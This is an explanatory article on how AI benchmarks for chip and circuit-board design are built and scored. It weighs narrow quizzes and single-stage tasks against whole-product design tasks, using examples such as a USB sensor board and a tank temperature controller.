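# AI benchmarks for hardware engineering and whether whole-product design tasks measure what models know

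## How hardware is designed and how a benchmark tests it

A hardware engineering benchmark is a fixed set of design problems, with a method for scoring the answers, used to measure how well AI models can design electronic devices. The models are mostly large language models, which write text and computer code. Many now work as agents, which take many steps on their own, such as opening files, running simulators, reading the error messages and trying again. Some benchmarks consist of short questions about electronics. Others give an agent one step of an engineer's job, and the most ambitious give it a description of a product and score the complete design. Researchers disagree about which of these best tests what a model knows, though attention has moved toward the larger tasks. *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) says the discussion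 has moved from whether models can answer questions about electronic design automation (EDA, the software engineers use to design circuits) to whether agents can "close the loop on real design tasks".

Most AI benchmarks for hardware engineering concern chips or printed circuit boards (PCBs). A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of transistors. A PCB is a sheet that carries finished chips and other parts and connects them with copper. Engineers design the two in different ways.

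### Designing a chip

Chip design starts with a written specification of what the chip must do, what it must connect to, and how fast, small and power-efficient it should be. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, such as a processor core, a memory and a USB interface, and decide how data will move among them. Engineers write each block in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit stores and computes on each tick of its clock. The RTL for a simple counter takes a few lines. On each tick, the counter stores zero if the reset signal is on; otherwise, it adds one to the stored number if the enable signal is on.

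Verification means checking whether the RTL does what the specification requires. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. They also use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. Both methods get harder to apply as designs grow. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, so simulation can only sample them, and formal proofs become unmanageable as the number of possible states grows.

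Once the RTL looks right, software does much of the remaining work, guided by engineers. Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's logic gates and their connections. Physical design then turns the netlist into a layout, in the steps that *AutoEDA* (2025) describes. Floorplanning arranges the large blocks on the silicon, placement sets the exact position of each gate, clock-tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal around the chip, and routing draws the metal wires. After final physical checks, the team sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, and tests the chips that come back.

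In practice, engineers don't follow these steps strictly in order. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as running through the whole flow, and a fault found at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Timing is a typical case. A 500 MHz clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds, so a signal has that long to get from one storage element to the next. An ordinary RTL simulation doesn't account for wire length. If routing produces a long wire and the signal takes 2.3 nanoseconds, the engineers have to move the blocks closer together or split the calculation over two ticks. Splitting it changes the RTL, which they then have to verify again.

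This checking, called verification, took roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, and most projects were behind schedule. Zheng and colleagues cite a higher estimate, 60 to 70% of development cost and schedule. Verification still doesn't catch everything. Harry Foster of Siemens, presenting the survey in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that only 5% of the chip respondents had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first chips back from the factory were good enough to go into production. Siemens sells verification tools and the respondents were describing their own projects, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But even if the true rate were several times higher, most designs that a professional team judged ready to manufacture would still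 have needed another round before production.

### Designing a board

A board designer starts from parts that other companies have already made. A simple example is a board that plugs into a USB port and reports temperature, humidity and air pressure to a computer. It must run on the 5 volts that USB supplies, communicate with the computer over the same cable, and be cheap.

The designer then selects parts from their datasheets, in which manufacturers describe each part's limits, pins and behaviour. Suppose the designer chooses the BME280, a sensor that measures all three quantities. Bosch Sensortec's *BME280 Datasheet* (2018) gives a supply range of 1.71 to 3.6 volts. USB supplies 5 volts, so this choice requires a second part, a regulator that lowers the voltage to, say, 3.3 volts. The sensor communicates over I²C or SPI, two common ways for chips to exchange data over a few wires. It has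 no USB connection, so the board also needs a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) to pass the readings on.

The sensor also constrains other parts of the circuit. An I²C wire needs a pull-up resistor, which holds the wire at a high voltage whenever no chip is pulling it low. On SparkFun's commercial board for the same sensor, these resistors connect to 3.3 volts; connecting them to 5 would put the sensor's pins above their permitted range. Under the usual I²C rule, a chip counts a signal as high once it reaches 70% of the chip's own supply voltage. A microcontroller running on 5 volts would therefore need a 3.5-volt signal, but the wire never rises above 3.3. The microcontroller should run on 3.3 volts too, so the regulator must be able to supply enough current for it.

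A different sensor would lead to a different board. Texas Instruments' *HDC1050* (2015) lists an absolute maximum supply of 6 volts, but that number alone doesn't establish that the sensor can run directly from the USB supply without a regulator. An absolute maximum is a limit on stress. Microchip's *Absolute Maximum Ratings* explains, for one of its own parts, that exceeding the limit may cause permanent damage and that staying within it doesn't guarantee the part will work. The sensor's operating voltages are in a separate table.

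After choosing the parts, the designer draws the schematic, a diagram of the parts and their connections, and the software uses it to produce the board's netlist. Layout comes next. In Altium's *PCB Design Basics for New Designers*, the designer sets the board's layers and design rules before placing any parts, so these early decisions limit how much room the wiring will have. The designer then places the parts and routes the board. *PCBWorld* (2026) defines board routing as drawing copper traces that connect the pads of each net (a group of pads that the circuit needs joined) while keeping different nets apart.

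Sierra Circuits, a board manufacturer, recommends running an automatic electrical rules check (ERC) once the schematic is complete and an automatic design rules check (DRC) after placement and routing. ERC looks for electrical mistakes, such as an input that nothing drives. DRC looks for breaches of manufacturing rules, such as traces too close together. A board can pass both checks and still give wrong readings. If the sensor board draws 50 milliamps through a linear regulator that drops 1.7 volts, the regulator gives off 85 milliwatts of heat. If the regulator is right beside the sensor, the sensor will read higher than the room's temperature.

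The designer exports the manufacturing files, a factory makes the bare board, and an assembler solders on the parts. The BME280 is 2.5 millimetres square with its contacts underneath, so nobody can inspect those joints by eye. The next step is bring-up, the first power-up, when an engineer measures the voltages, loads the microcontroller's program and checks whether a reading arrives. The 5-volt mistake may be discovered only at this stage, after the board has been built. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2026) points out that a flaw missed at one stage carries through the later ones and raises cost and delay, and that fixing it usually means building the board again. Some flaws also get past bring-up. The paper mentions a 2025 recall of Medtronic ventilators over failing capacitors on a circuit board.

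### The parts of a benchmark

The vocabulary of agent benchmarks comes largely from software and carries over to hardware with little change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some part of the agent's performance, though people can also act as graders. Anthropic uses "harness" for two pieces of software. An agent harness turns a model into an agent by handling its inputs and tool calls, while an evaluation harness runs the tasks and collects the scores. On its own, "harness" usually means the software around the model, with its tools, instructions, feedback and limits. Anthropic also separates the transcript, a record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of things at the end. The two can differ, for example when an agent writes that the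 board is finished but the project folder is empty.

*EDA Bench* (2026), for example, has 35 tasks, each based on a public open-source hardware project. The agent receives written instructions and a working copy of KiCad, a free program for board design, and has to leave a complete KiCad project in a particular folder. The original engineers' board is the reference design, a known working solution that shows the task is possible. The test environment does not include that board or the grader's list of connectors and the behaviour required at each one. The grader reads the submitted files, determines which points the copper connects, matches the connectors to its list, simulates the circuit and runs ERC and DRC. A board with a different internal design from the reference can still score well if it behaves correctly at its connectors.

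Each task receives a score *s* between 0 and 1. Serious faults such as a short circuit put a ceiling on it, so an agent cannot pile up marks for good details on a board that would not work. The overall score is a weighted average,

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₃₅s₃₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₃₅),

where the weight *w* rises with difficulty from 1 to 5. There are only five tasks at the top level, 14% of the total, but they carry about 23% of the weight. Someone who cared mainly about simple boards could reasonably choose other weights and might get another ranking.

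*EDA Bench* treats scores as properties of the complete harness, including its web search, tools and procedure for repairing errors, and warns against reading them as facts about the model. The same model may get a different score if any part of the harness changes.

Chance comes in as well, because a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Benchmark designers therefore often run several attempts, which Anthropic calls trials, and summarise them in one of two ways. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

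pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With *p* at 75% and three attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. Pass@3 is the useful figure if an engineer can easily pick out the good board among the three, but it is nearly irrelevant if every design goes straight to the factory.

### Questions, stages and whole products

Tasks based on the sensor board can vary widely in size. A narrow question, such as "What is the highest supply voltage the BME280 accepts?", has a short answer that a grader can check against a key. *PCB-Bench* includes more than 1,800 question-and-answer pairs of this general kind, about placing and routing parts on boards. In a single-stage task, the agent receives the inputs to one design step and must produce the output. In *PCBWorld*, agents only route boards whose circuits are already designed, including 679 real open-source designs. A whole-product, or end-to-end,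 task would start with "a USB-powered board that reports temperature, humidity and pressure" and leave the regulator, the pull-up resistors and everything else to the agent.

The boundaries between these sizes are not sharp, and what counts as "end-to-end" depends a good deal on where a benchmark's designers choose to start and stop. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which covers the physical design of chips, contains all three sizes. It has 133 items on concepts, tool reports and timing, 210 tasks that require a script for a design tool, and 10 designs that the agent must take all the way to a finished layout, the smallest with 176 cells (roughly, gates) and the largest with 1.5 million. Yet even those 10 start from completed RTL, which already defines what the chip does. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) has 300 board design tasks that start from functional requirements but stop at the netlist,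 before any layout. It leads the model through four steps: divide the circuit into modules, assign components to each, connect each module internally, then join the modules together. These tasks cover far more than a single stage but less than a whole product, and the model does not have to work out the plan for itself.

### Whether the score measures what it should

Nobody can observe hardware design ability directly, so a benchmark measures something observable in its place. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim made from the score. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering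 word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model could fail by misreading a problem or making an arithmetic mistake, and neither is quite a failure of reasoning.

Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks. In 61.2% of them, the phenomenon being tested combined several abilities, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' agreement was imperfect, averaging 0.52 on a sample that two people coded, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also covered only leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so it could have missed benchmarks from specialist engineering venues. Still, the pattern is broad enough to concern anyone building a hardware benchmark, because designing a board combines many abilities.

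They advise measuring the components separately where possible. If a benchmark requires background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, its designers should test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores. For the sensor board, that would mean checking whether the model can read a supply range from a datasheet before treating a burnt-out sensor as a design failure. They acknowledge that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate.

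Comparing benchmarks with each other provides another kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If datasheet quizzes and whole-board tasks both measure hardware knowledge, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. If whole-board scores instead correlated much more strongly with general programming skill than with quiz scores, it would be hard to call them a measure of hardware knowledge in particular.

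### Four things "knowing" can mean

"What a model knows" can mean more than one thing. In the simplest sense, a model knows a fact if it can recall it. For example, it knows the BME280's supply limit if it answers "3.6 volts" without access to any document. Closed-book questions test little besides this kind of recall.

A model may also be able to look up the fact. The BME280's datasheet is 55 pages long, and finding the right number in it takes some understanding, such as knowing the difference between an absolute maximum and an operating range. Working engineers look up values like this constantly, and few would think less of a colleague for doing so.

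A model that knows a fact may still fail to apply it. It can quote 3.6 volts correctly and then draw a schematic that connects the sensor straight to the USB supply. Qiu and colleagues give the model the component datasheets, already converted into a structured form, so their tasks mostly test whether it can apply facts, with little need for recall and not much for searching. *EDA Bench*, by contrast, lets agents search the web in its standard setting. Because the original projects are public there, it describes itself as a test of reconstruction under open access, not of closed-book invention.

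Finally, a model may be able to keep many such facts consistent across a design. On the sensor board, the regulator, the pull-up resistors and the microcontroller's supply must all be compatible, and a late change to one can cause an unnoticed fault in another. Microcontroller pins are a common source of mistakes because one pin can often serve as a digital output, an analogue input or a timed pulse output, but only one at a time. Someone who designs the heater and display circuits separately can assign the same pin to both, even though each choice is correct on its own. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in chip design, and identifies the central challenge as keeping the meaning consistent across specification, model, code and tests, rather than automating each task in isolation.

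Consistency is much more demanding than application, partly because errors accumulate. If a design depends on 200 decisions and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all 200 right about 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real decisions aren't independent and an agent that checks its work can repair some of its errors. But it shows how a model could answer nearly every question correctly and still seldom produce a working board.

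People disagree about benchmarks partly because they have different abilities in mind. A company deciding whether to let an agent design its boards cares about application and consistency, and hardly minds whether the model remembered the 3.6 volts or looked it up. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned in training may care a great deal about recall, which designing a whole board tests only very indirectly.

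## The case for narrow questions and single-stage tasks

Hardware benchmarks began with small tasks. VerilogEval and RTLLM, both from 2023, give a model a written description of one circuit module and require it to write the register-transfer-level (RTL) code in Verilog, a common language for describing circuits. A simulator feeds the same inputs to the model's module and a reference module, then compares the outputs. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) counts 156 problems in the main human-written version of VerilogEval. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modules in VerilogEval's second edition average 16 lines and that the best systems now pass more than 95% of the problems. Both benchmarks are mostly of historical interest, but later designers have kept the format and made the problems harder.

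The format has lasted partly because it is practical. In *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired real bugs in open-source chip projects at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $1.81 per bug, depending on the model. At the top price, all 417 tasks cost about $755. (This benchmark is unrelated to the board-design benchmark of the same name by Qiu and colleagues.) When tasks are cheap, a benchmark can include many of them, so a lucky guess or a slip affects the overall score less. Grading is usually simple too. A multiple-choice question needs only an answer key, and for a bug repair the grader can rerun a test that failed before the fix.

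The strongest argument for small tasks, though, is that a wrong answer points to a particular gap.

### One total, many explanations

Suppose a board needs 20 independent decisions, and one wrong decision ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 95% of the time will produce a working board in

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36,

or about 36% of attempts. Now take a lopsided model. It never errs on 19 of the decisions, but it gets the last one, say the choice of voltage regulator, right only 36% of the time. It also succeeds in 36% of attempts. Nobody could tell the two models apart from the total, and a thousand more attempts wouldn't help, because both totals would settle at the same number.

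Fifty questions on each decision would distinguish the two models. The even model would get 47 or 48 right on every topic, while the lopsided model would get full marks on 19 topics and about 18 out of 50 on regulators. Anyone trying to improve the models needs to know this, because perfecting the choice of regulator would raise the lopsided model's whole-design score from 36% to 100%, but the even model's only from 36% to 38%.

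An engineer could find the bad regulators by inspecting the failed boards, but that takes an expert's time for every board. If the power supply is dead, the engineer also can't easily tell whether the sensor circuit it powers would have worked.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) runs the same arithmetic in the other direction. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently and without correcting itself, its success rate falls to *s* after

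H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 13 or 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 34 steps at 98% and 69 steps at 99%. So a rise from 98% to 99%, which looks trivial on a quiz, doubles the size of the design that the model can finish half the time. Small tests are a good way to measure such a rise, since they can supply the hundreds of trials it takes to detect it. They are also an easy way to underrate it.

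### When the decisions depend on each other

The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they aren't, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 95%, even with each of the 20 decisions right 95% of the time. It would be 95% if the errors always occurred together, for instance because the model misread the specification of one board in 20 and got everything on that board wrong. It would be zero if every board had exactly one error.

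Less extreme cases also change the success rate a lot. If half the boards are easy, with every decision right, and half are hard, with each decision right 90% of the time, the average accuracy per decision is still 95%, but the success rate is (1 + 0.90^20) / 2, or about 56%. If every decision is equally hard but the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the success rate is about 60%.

Researchers have not settled which pattern describes AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time could explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. Ord now thinks the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that results from a collection of different tasks can't show this. Even if each task has its own constant risk, the combined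 risk will seem to fall when easy and hard tasks are mixed, because the tasks on which agents last longest are mostly the easy ones. However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found in experiments that accuracy per step isn't constant.

Even when stages depend on each other, the total score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. If anything, dependence allows more combinations of strengths and weaknesses to fit a score of 36%. But it also means that nobody can calculate the whole-product score from the stage scores, which is the main weakness of small tests.

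### What small tests have located

*PCB-Bench* shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of narrow questions. Its experts drew up a syllabus from textbooks, training courses, web pages and the output of commercial AI models. They prepared about 3,700 text items on more than 25 subtopics, with each question in an open version and a multiple-choice version. One question is why high-frequency traces should stay away from analogue circuits (they couple electromagnetically and spoil the analogue signal). About 500 more items combine a question with a picture. The last part uses 174 real board projects, but the model only describes the board from a screenshot and doesn't design anything.

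On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, scored between 92% and 99% in all four text categories. Llama 4 Maverick scored 92% on the general principles of routing but 49% on the fine details of placement. Its average over the four categories was about 73%, which doesn't show how weak it was on placement details.

These scores should be discounted somewhat because each question has five options. Blind guessing gets 20%, and *PCB-Bench* acknowledges that a model can also eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one. Open questions avoid guessing but are much harder to grade. *PCB-Bench* grades them with programs that measure how similar an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. On the fine details of placement, the very small Ministral 3B scored 0.58 on one of these measures and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.56, although their multiple-choice results on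 the same material were 43% and 94%. It is unlikely that the small model gave the better answers. Questions with short, fixed answers are easy to grade, but that advantage is soon lost when the model has to explain something.

Single-stage tasks avoid this problem because a simulator can run the result. For *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP), Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) had about 35 hardware engineers write 1,313 problems and kept 783 after quality checks. Of these, 617 take a single reply and 166 suit agents with tools. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the single-reply coding problems. It passed 48% of those that involved turning a specification into RTL and 53% of those that involved fixing a bug, but only 6% of those that involved writing a testbench's checker, which decides whether the simulated circuit's output is correct. Because RTL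 and testbenches use the same language, a developer who saw only the 34% would be unlikely to guess that the model was so much worse at writing checkers. These models are long out of date and newer ones may not have this gap, but someone would need to test the categories separately to find out.

*ChipBench* divides the work more finely. Its tasks are to write 44 modules, repair 89 broken ones, and write 132 reference models, which are programs in ordinary software languages that predict what a circuit should do. Yu and colleagues planted the bugs themselves, so they know what kind each one is. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 58% of the arithmetic bugs on its first attempt but only 33% of the bugs in state machines (circuits that step through a fixed set of states). Its success rate was 31% for writing modules and 13% for writing reference models in Python.

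The state-machine result is less informative than it looks, because the 33% is only two bugs out of six. The percentages for the different bug types fit whole numbers of cases only if the 89 bugs comprise 30 assignment, 29 timing, 24 arithmetic and 6 state-machine bugs. The overall debugging score gives each type equal weight, so one state-machine bug counts five times as much as one assignment bug. *PCB-Bench* has a similar problem. Every model's score for spotting wiring errors in pictures is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that there are only 11 such questions. A benchmark can include many small tasks, but it needs enough in every category to diagnose a model's weaknesses, and designers don't always provide them.

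A benchmark can also define its stages by the kind of judgement they require. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested 12 models on the design of vibration energy harvesters, small vibrating beams that power sensors without batteries. Its 763 tasks cover four phases of the work. The grader uses standard beam equations to calculate a design's power, stress, movement and resonant frequency, so grading needs no human judges or other AI model. Each phase has its own scoring scale.

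| What the model must do | Tasks | Leading model | Lead over a close rival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a brief is complete and feasible | 240 | Qwen3-Max | 0.025 (−0.078 to 0.121) |
| Improve a design using feedback | 208 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.151 (0.112 to 0.189) |
| Recover from a misleading design history | 156 | Hunyuan Hy3 | 1.9 points (−3.2 to 7.1) |
| Rank working designs by stated priorities | 159 | GPT-5.4 | 0.013 (−0.024 to 0.050) |

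Each of the four phases has a different winner, as Su and colleagues emphasise, but three of the leads are small enough to be chance. Better evidence is that a model's rank in one phase is a weak predictor of its rank in another, with correlations from −0.26 to 0.38. GPT-5.4, for example, came first at ranking designs and ninth at improving them.

The errors are specific enough to act on. When a brief lacked essential information or asked for something impossible, the average model started designing anyway in 68% of cases. On the sensor board, this would be like picking a regulator without knowing the supply voltage. In the recovery phase, models usually moved away from the bad design but failed to reach a good one. Su and colleagues suspected that the misleading history was still interfering, so they replaced it with a short summary from the grader. On a sample of 36 tasks, average success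 rose from 50% to 63%. The summary also gave the best valid design so far and the limits that the current design broke, so removing the old history may not explain the whole gain.

A much larger experiment supports the idea that locating an error is valuable in itself. In *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four current agents wrote RTL for hardware that runs language models. In one version of the experiment, the tests available to the agent reported only wrong outputs, while in another they identified the first stored number that differed from the correct one. The more precise feedback raised the share of acceptable designs in all 12 combinations of agent and task, by 25 to 47 percentage points, and cut the agent time per acceptable design from 13.4 hours to 6.5. The support is by analogy, because this feedback went to an agent at work and was not a benchmark score for a developer.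 But a developer is in much the same position, since knowing only that the output is wrong gives little indication of what to fix.

### Good parts and broken products

The main objection is that a model can score well on each stage and still fail to design a working product. The starkest example is the board-design benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, which has 300 tasks and a library of 2,914 component datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of six models, passed 78% of the checks on connections and 68% of those on simulated behaviour, but only 8% of its complete designs were correct.

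The 78% and 68% are shares of individual checks passed, and a working board has to pass all of its checks, so multiplying them to get 53% doesn't predict the share of boards that work. If the checks were independent, a design with a 78% chance of passing each one would pass ten in a row only 8% of the time. The partial scores also didn't reliably predict how the models ranked on complete designs. GPT-5.2 came fourth on both kinds of check but second on complete designs, though its margin over third place was only about four boards.

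Putting parts together seems to be a separate ability that isolated tasks can miss entirely, so accumulated errors are probably not the whole explanation. When Yu and colleagues supplied the smaller modules, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a correct top-level module in two of six cases. When they required the complete hierarchy of modules, every model failed, and the researchers left those tasks out of the benchmark as too hard. In CVDP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% on questions about testbenches, compared with 6% on writing testbench checkers. Another AI model graded the answers to the questions, perhaps generously, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

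*Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration. It tests seven openly available models on routine operations in a replica of a commercial design tool, such as adding ports to a component and connecting them. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, stayed within 14% of the much larger Gemma 4 31B on five of the six groups of tasks, but fell 47% behind on the group that mixed references to earlier work with chains of dependent operations. Liparulo and Pierri restored the correct state of the design after every task, so an earlier mistake couldn't make a later task impossible. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger drop, from 75% of the required operations on self-contained requests to 14% on the two groups that relied on earlier work, but the harness probably accounts for much of it. For those figures, the model started every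 task without a record of the previous ones. In its best configuration, it completed 54% of the operations on requests such as "add the same port to the component created in the previous task".

Supporters of small tasks can accept all of this and still argue that the solution is more small tasks. Liparulo and Pierri found the smaller Gemma model's weakness by testing for it separately, with a group of only 40 tasks. Other failures of integration look just as testable. Qiu and colleagues report that models almost always connected pins with a clear conventional name, such as the data pin of an I²C bus, but often went wrong on pins with several possible functions or on duplicate ground pins. A benchmark designer could easily write 200 questions about those pins. Cui and colleagues found that some agents corrected the RTL but did not update the separate file describing the same registers, a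 failure narrow enough to test separately.

Stage scores can also be calculated so that they multiply to give the end-to-end pass rate. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) puts each generated design through five stages of validation and reports a pass rate for each stage beside the end-to-end rate. It also reports conditional yields, which are the share of designs reaching a stage that pass it. Say 80 designs out of 100 work in simulation, and 60 of those 80 also pass synthesis. The yields are 80% and 75%, and their product is 60%, which is the end-to-end rate. This works however strongly the stages depend on each other, because each yield is calculated only from designs that passed the earlier stages.

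Getting those yields requires running complete designs, so this reply preserves only part of the original claim. A set of small tests can explain why a product fails, but it can't establish that the product works, because it covers only the interactions that the test designers thought of. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 148 designs passed all of the agents' own tests, which ranged from single operations to the full design, but failed the final tests.

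An engineer who wants help with one stage, and will do or check the rest, can use the score for that stage directly. Su and colleagues present *VEHBench* as a test of assistance, not as certification for autonomous design. In a simulation, they used one set of tasks to choose a model for each phase and another set to test the combination. The combination reached 94.5% of the best available score, averaged over the four phases, compared with 89.2% for the best single model. Almost all of the gain came from replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro in the recovery phase.

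## The case for whole-product tasks

Su and colleagues could choose a separate model for each phase of their harvester designs because their grader scores each phase alone. Much of engineering doesn't divide so neatly. The right choice for a product can look poor within one stage, because an option that looks excellent there can cause trouble two stages later. People who favour whole-product tasks think these trade-offs between parts make up most of the job, and that a benchmark doesn't test them when it splits the job into pieces.

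### What disappears when a task is cut up

Take a signal that must pass through two blocks of a chip within 2 nanoseconds. Either block can be made faster, but it then uses more energy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a block's energy is a constant divided by the time it is allowed, and the constants are 9 and 1. If the blocks get d₁ and d₂ nanoseconds, the total energy is

E = 9/d₁ + 1/d₂, with d₁ + d₂ = 2.

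A benchmark that sets each block as a separate task has to fix each block's time in advance, and 1 nanosecond each is the obvious choice. The best possible answers then use 9 + 1 = 10 units of energy. An engineer in charge of both blocks would give the first 1.5 nanoseconds and the second 0.5, for a total of 6 + 2 = 8. So a model with perfect marks on both tasks would still produce a chip that uses 25% more energy than necessary, and the marks wouldn't show whether the model could have found the better split.

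A supporter of small tasks could add a third task, on dividing the time between the two blocks. That works if the benchmark supplies the constants. On a real chip, designers don't know the constants until they have at least sketched both blocks, and a task that includes the sketching is already close to a whole-design task.

Chip placement offers evidence for the argument. Running the rest of the design flow after every placement is slow, so researchers often score placement algorithms on quick intermediate measures. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that these measures are often inconsistent with the speed, power and area of the final design. A better score at one stage therefore need not mean a better chip. The finding concerns specialised placement algorithms, so it is weak evidence about language models.

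Tasks for language models can also contain trade-offs of this kind. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 145 tasks from near the end of the design flow, in which they must fix violations of manufacturing rules or meet targets for speed, power and area. A change that meets one of these targets can make another harder to meet, and a grader that checked only the first target would count the change as a success.

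One track of *AIChipBench*, the accelerator benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether an agent can speed up a design without using much more hardware. The agent starts from a correct design and must make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more lookup tables, the small logic units of a reprogrammable chip. The overall score is 100 × c × q, where c is the share of acceptable designs on the correctness track and q is the share of improved designs on this one. An agent that succeeded on half of each track would score 25, about what the two leading agents got.

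An open task also allows solutions the examiner didn't foresee. On the sensor board, a linear regulator gave off 85 milliwatts beside the sensor and made it read high. In a placement task, the only remedy is to move the two parts apart. In a task about choosing a regulator, the remedy is a switching regulator, which wastes less power but usually needs more parts. Someone designing the whole product could leave the board alone and change the microcontroller's program so that everything wakes for one second in every hundred. If the board draws almost nothing while asleep, the average heat falls to about 0.85 milliwatts, with no added parts. This solution can't earn credit in either of the smaller tasks because they don't include the program.

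The grader has to allow for such solutions, so it must judge how the product behaves and ignore how closely it resembles the reference design. *EDA Bench* does this by judging a board's behavior at its connectors.

### EngDesign, from prompt to score

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the general case early, and for much more than electronics. It says that its benchmark, EngDesign, "not only measures what models know but what they can actually design". EngDesign has 101 tasks in nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control systems, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analogue chips, robotics and signal processing. Graduate students and researchers proposed the tasks, and faculty experts reviewed them. Each has a description, a scoring rubric, a program that tests the submitted design, and a reference design that meets every requirement.

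Designing a temperature controller for a heated, stirred tank illustrates the need for simulation. Infinitely many controllers can regulate the temperature acceptably, so a design can't be graded against an answer key. A version with invented numbers shows how such a task runs.

The prompt describes a tank that warms by one degree for every 1% of heater power and has a time constant of 10 minutes. It asks for a controller that raises the temperature by 10 degrees and meets four requirements:

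- The temperature comes within 2% of the full rise in 15 minutes and stays there.
- It overshoots by no more than 5%.
- The heater never exceeds 30% of its power.
- The phase margin, a reserve against delays that could make the system unstable, is at least 60 degrees.

The model must reply in a fixed format, with one field for its reasoning and another for the design. Here the design is just two numbers, K and L, in the rule

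heater power = K × (current error) + L × (accumulated error),

where the error is the gap between the desired and actual temperatures. A model that knows some control theory can set L to K/10, which cancels the tank's own slow response. The temperature then approaches its target smoothly and takes about 39/K minutes to come within 2%. The heater starts at 10K percent of its power. The time limit therefore requires K to be at least 2.6, and the heater limit requires it to be at most 3.

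The grader extracts the two numbers and simulates the tank. With K = 2.8 and L = 0.28, the temperature settles in 14 minutes without overshooting and the heater peaks at 28%, so the design passes with 100 points. With K = 2.8 and L = 2, the system is stable, but the temperature overshoots by about 29% and the design misses the other three requirements as well. It fails, though it might still earn some points under the rubric. Guo and colleagues mention 20 out of 100 as a possible mark for a stable controller that meets only part of the specification. The grader returns the pass or fail, the score and a log of the simulation.

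Heating the tank faster takes more power, so the model has to find the narrow range that satisfies the limits on both speed and heater power. But the prompt has already fixed the heater. A more open task would let the model choose that too, and a bigger heater would heat the tank faster but cost more. EngDesign tests much more than a quiz does, but a task like this one still leaves out many of the choices involved in designing a product.

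Benchmark designers also differ on whether to give partial credit. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for physics-based engineering design, requires a submission to pass its validity checks before it receives any performance score. Some of its circuit tasks have about 50 checks, covering geometry, connections, heat and whether the simulation is reliable. Withholding a score until a design passes suits products in which one fault makes everything else worthless, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

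EngDesign's model results are now out of date. Guo and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, with three attempts at each task. The best, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% overall, and no model passed any of the five analogue chip tasks. On a selection of 71 tasks, they gave the model its score and log and let it try again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks, but the models still failed on analogue chips.

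By September 2026, *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) had reported pass rates between 8% and 78% for 15 combinations of model and harness, on 50 analogue tasks from 17 chip designers. The zero scores of 2025 were therefore not a lasting limit. Better models don't explain all of the improvement, because the tasks were different and the agents had two hours per attempt and a circuit simulator.

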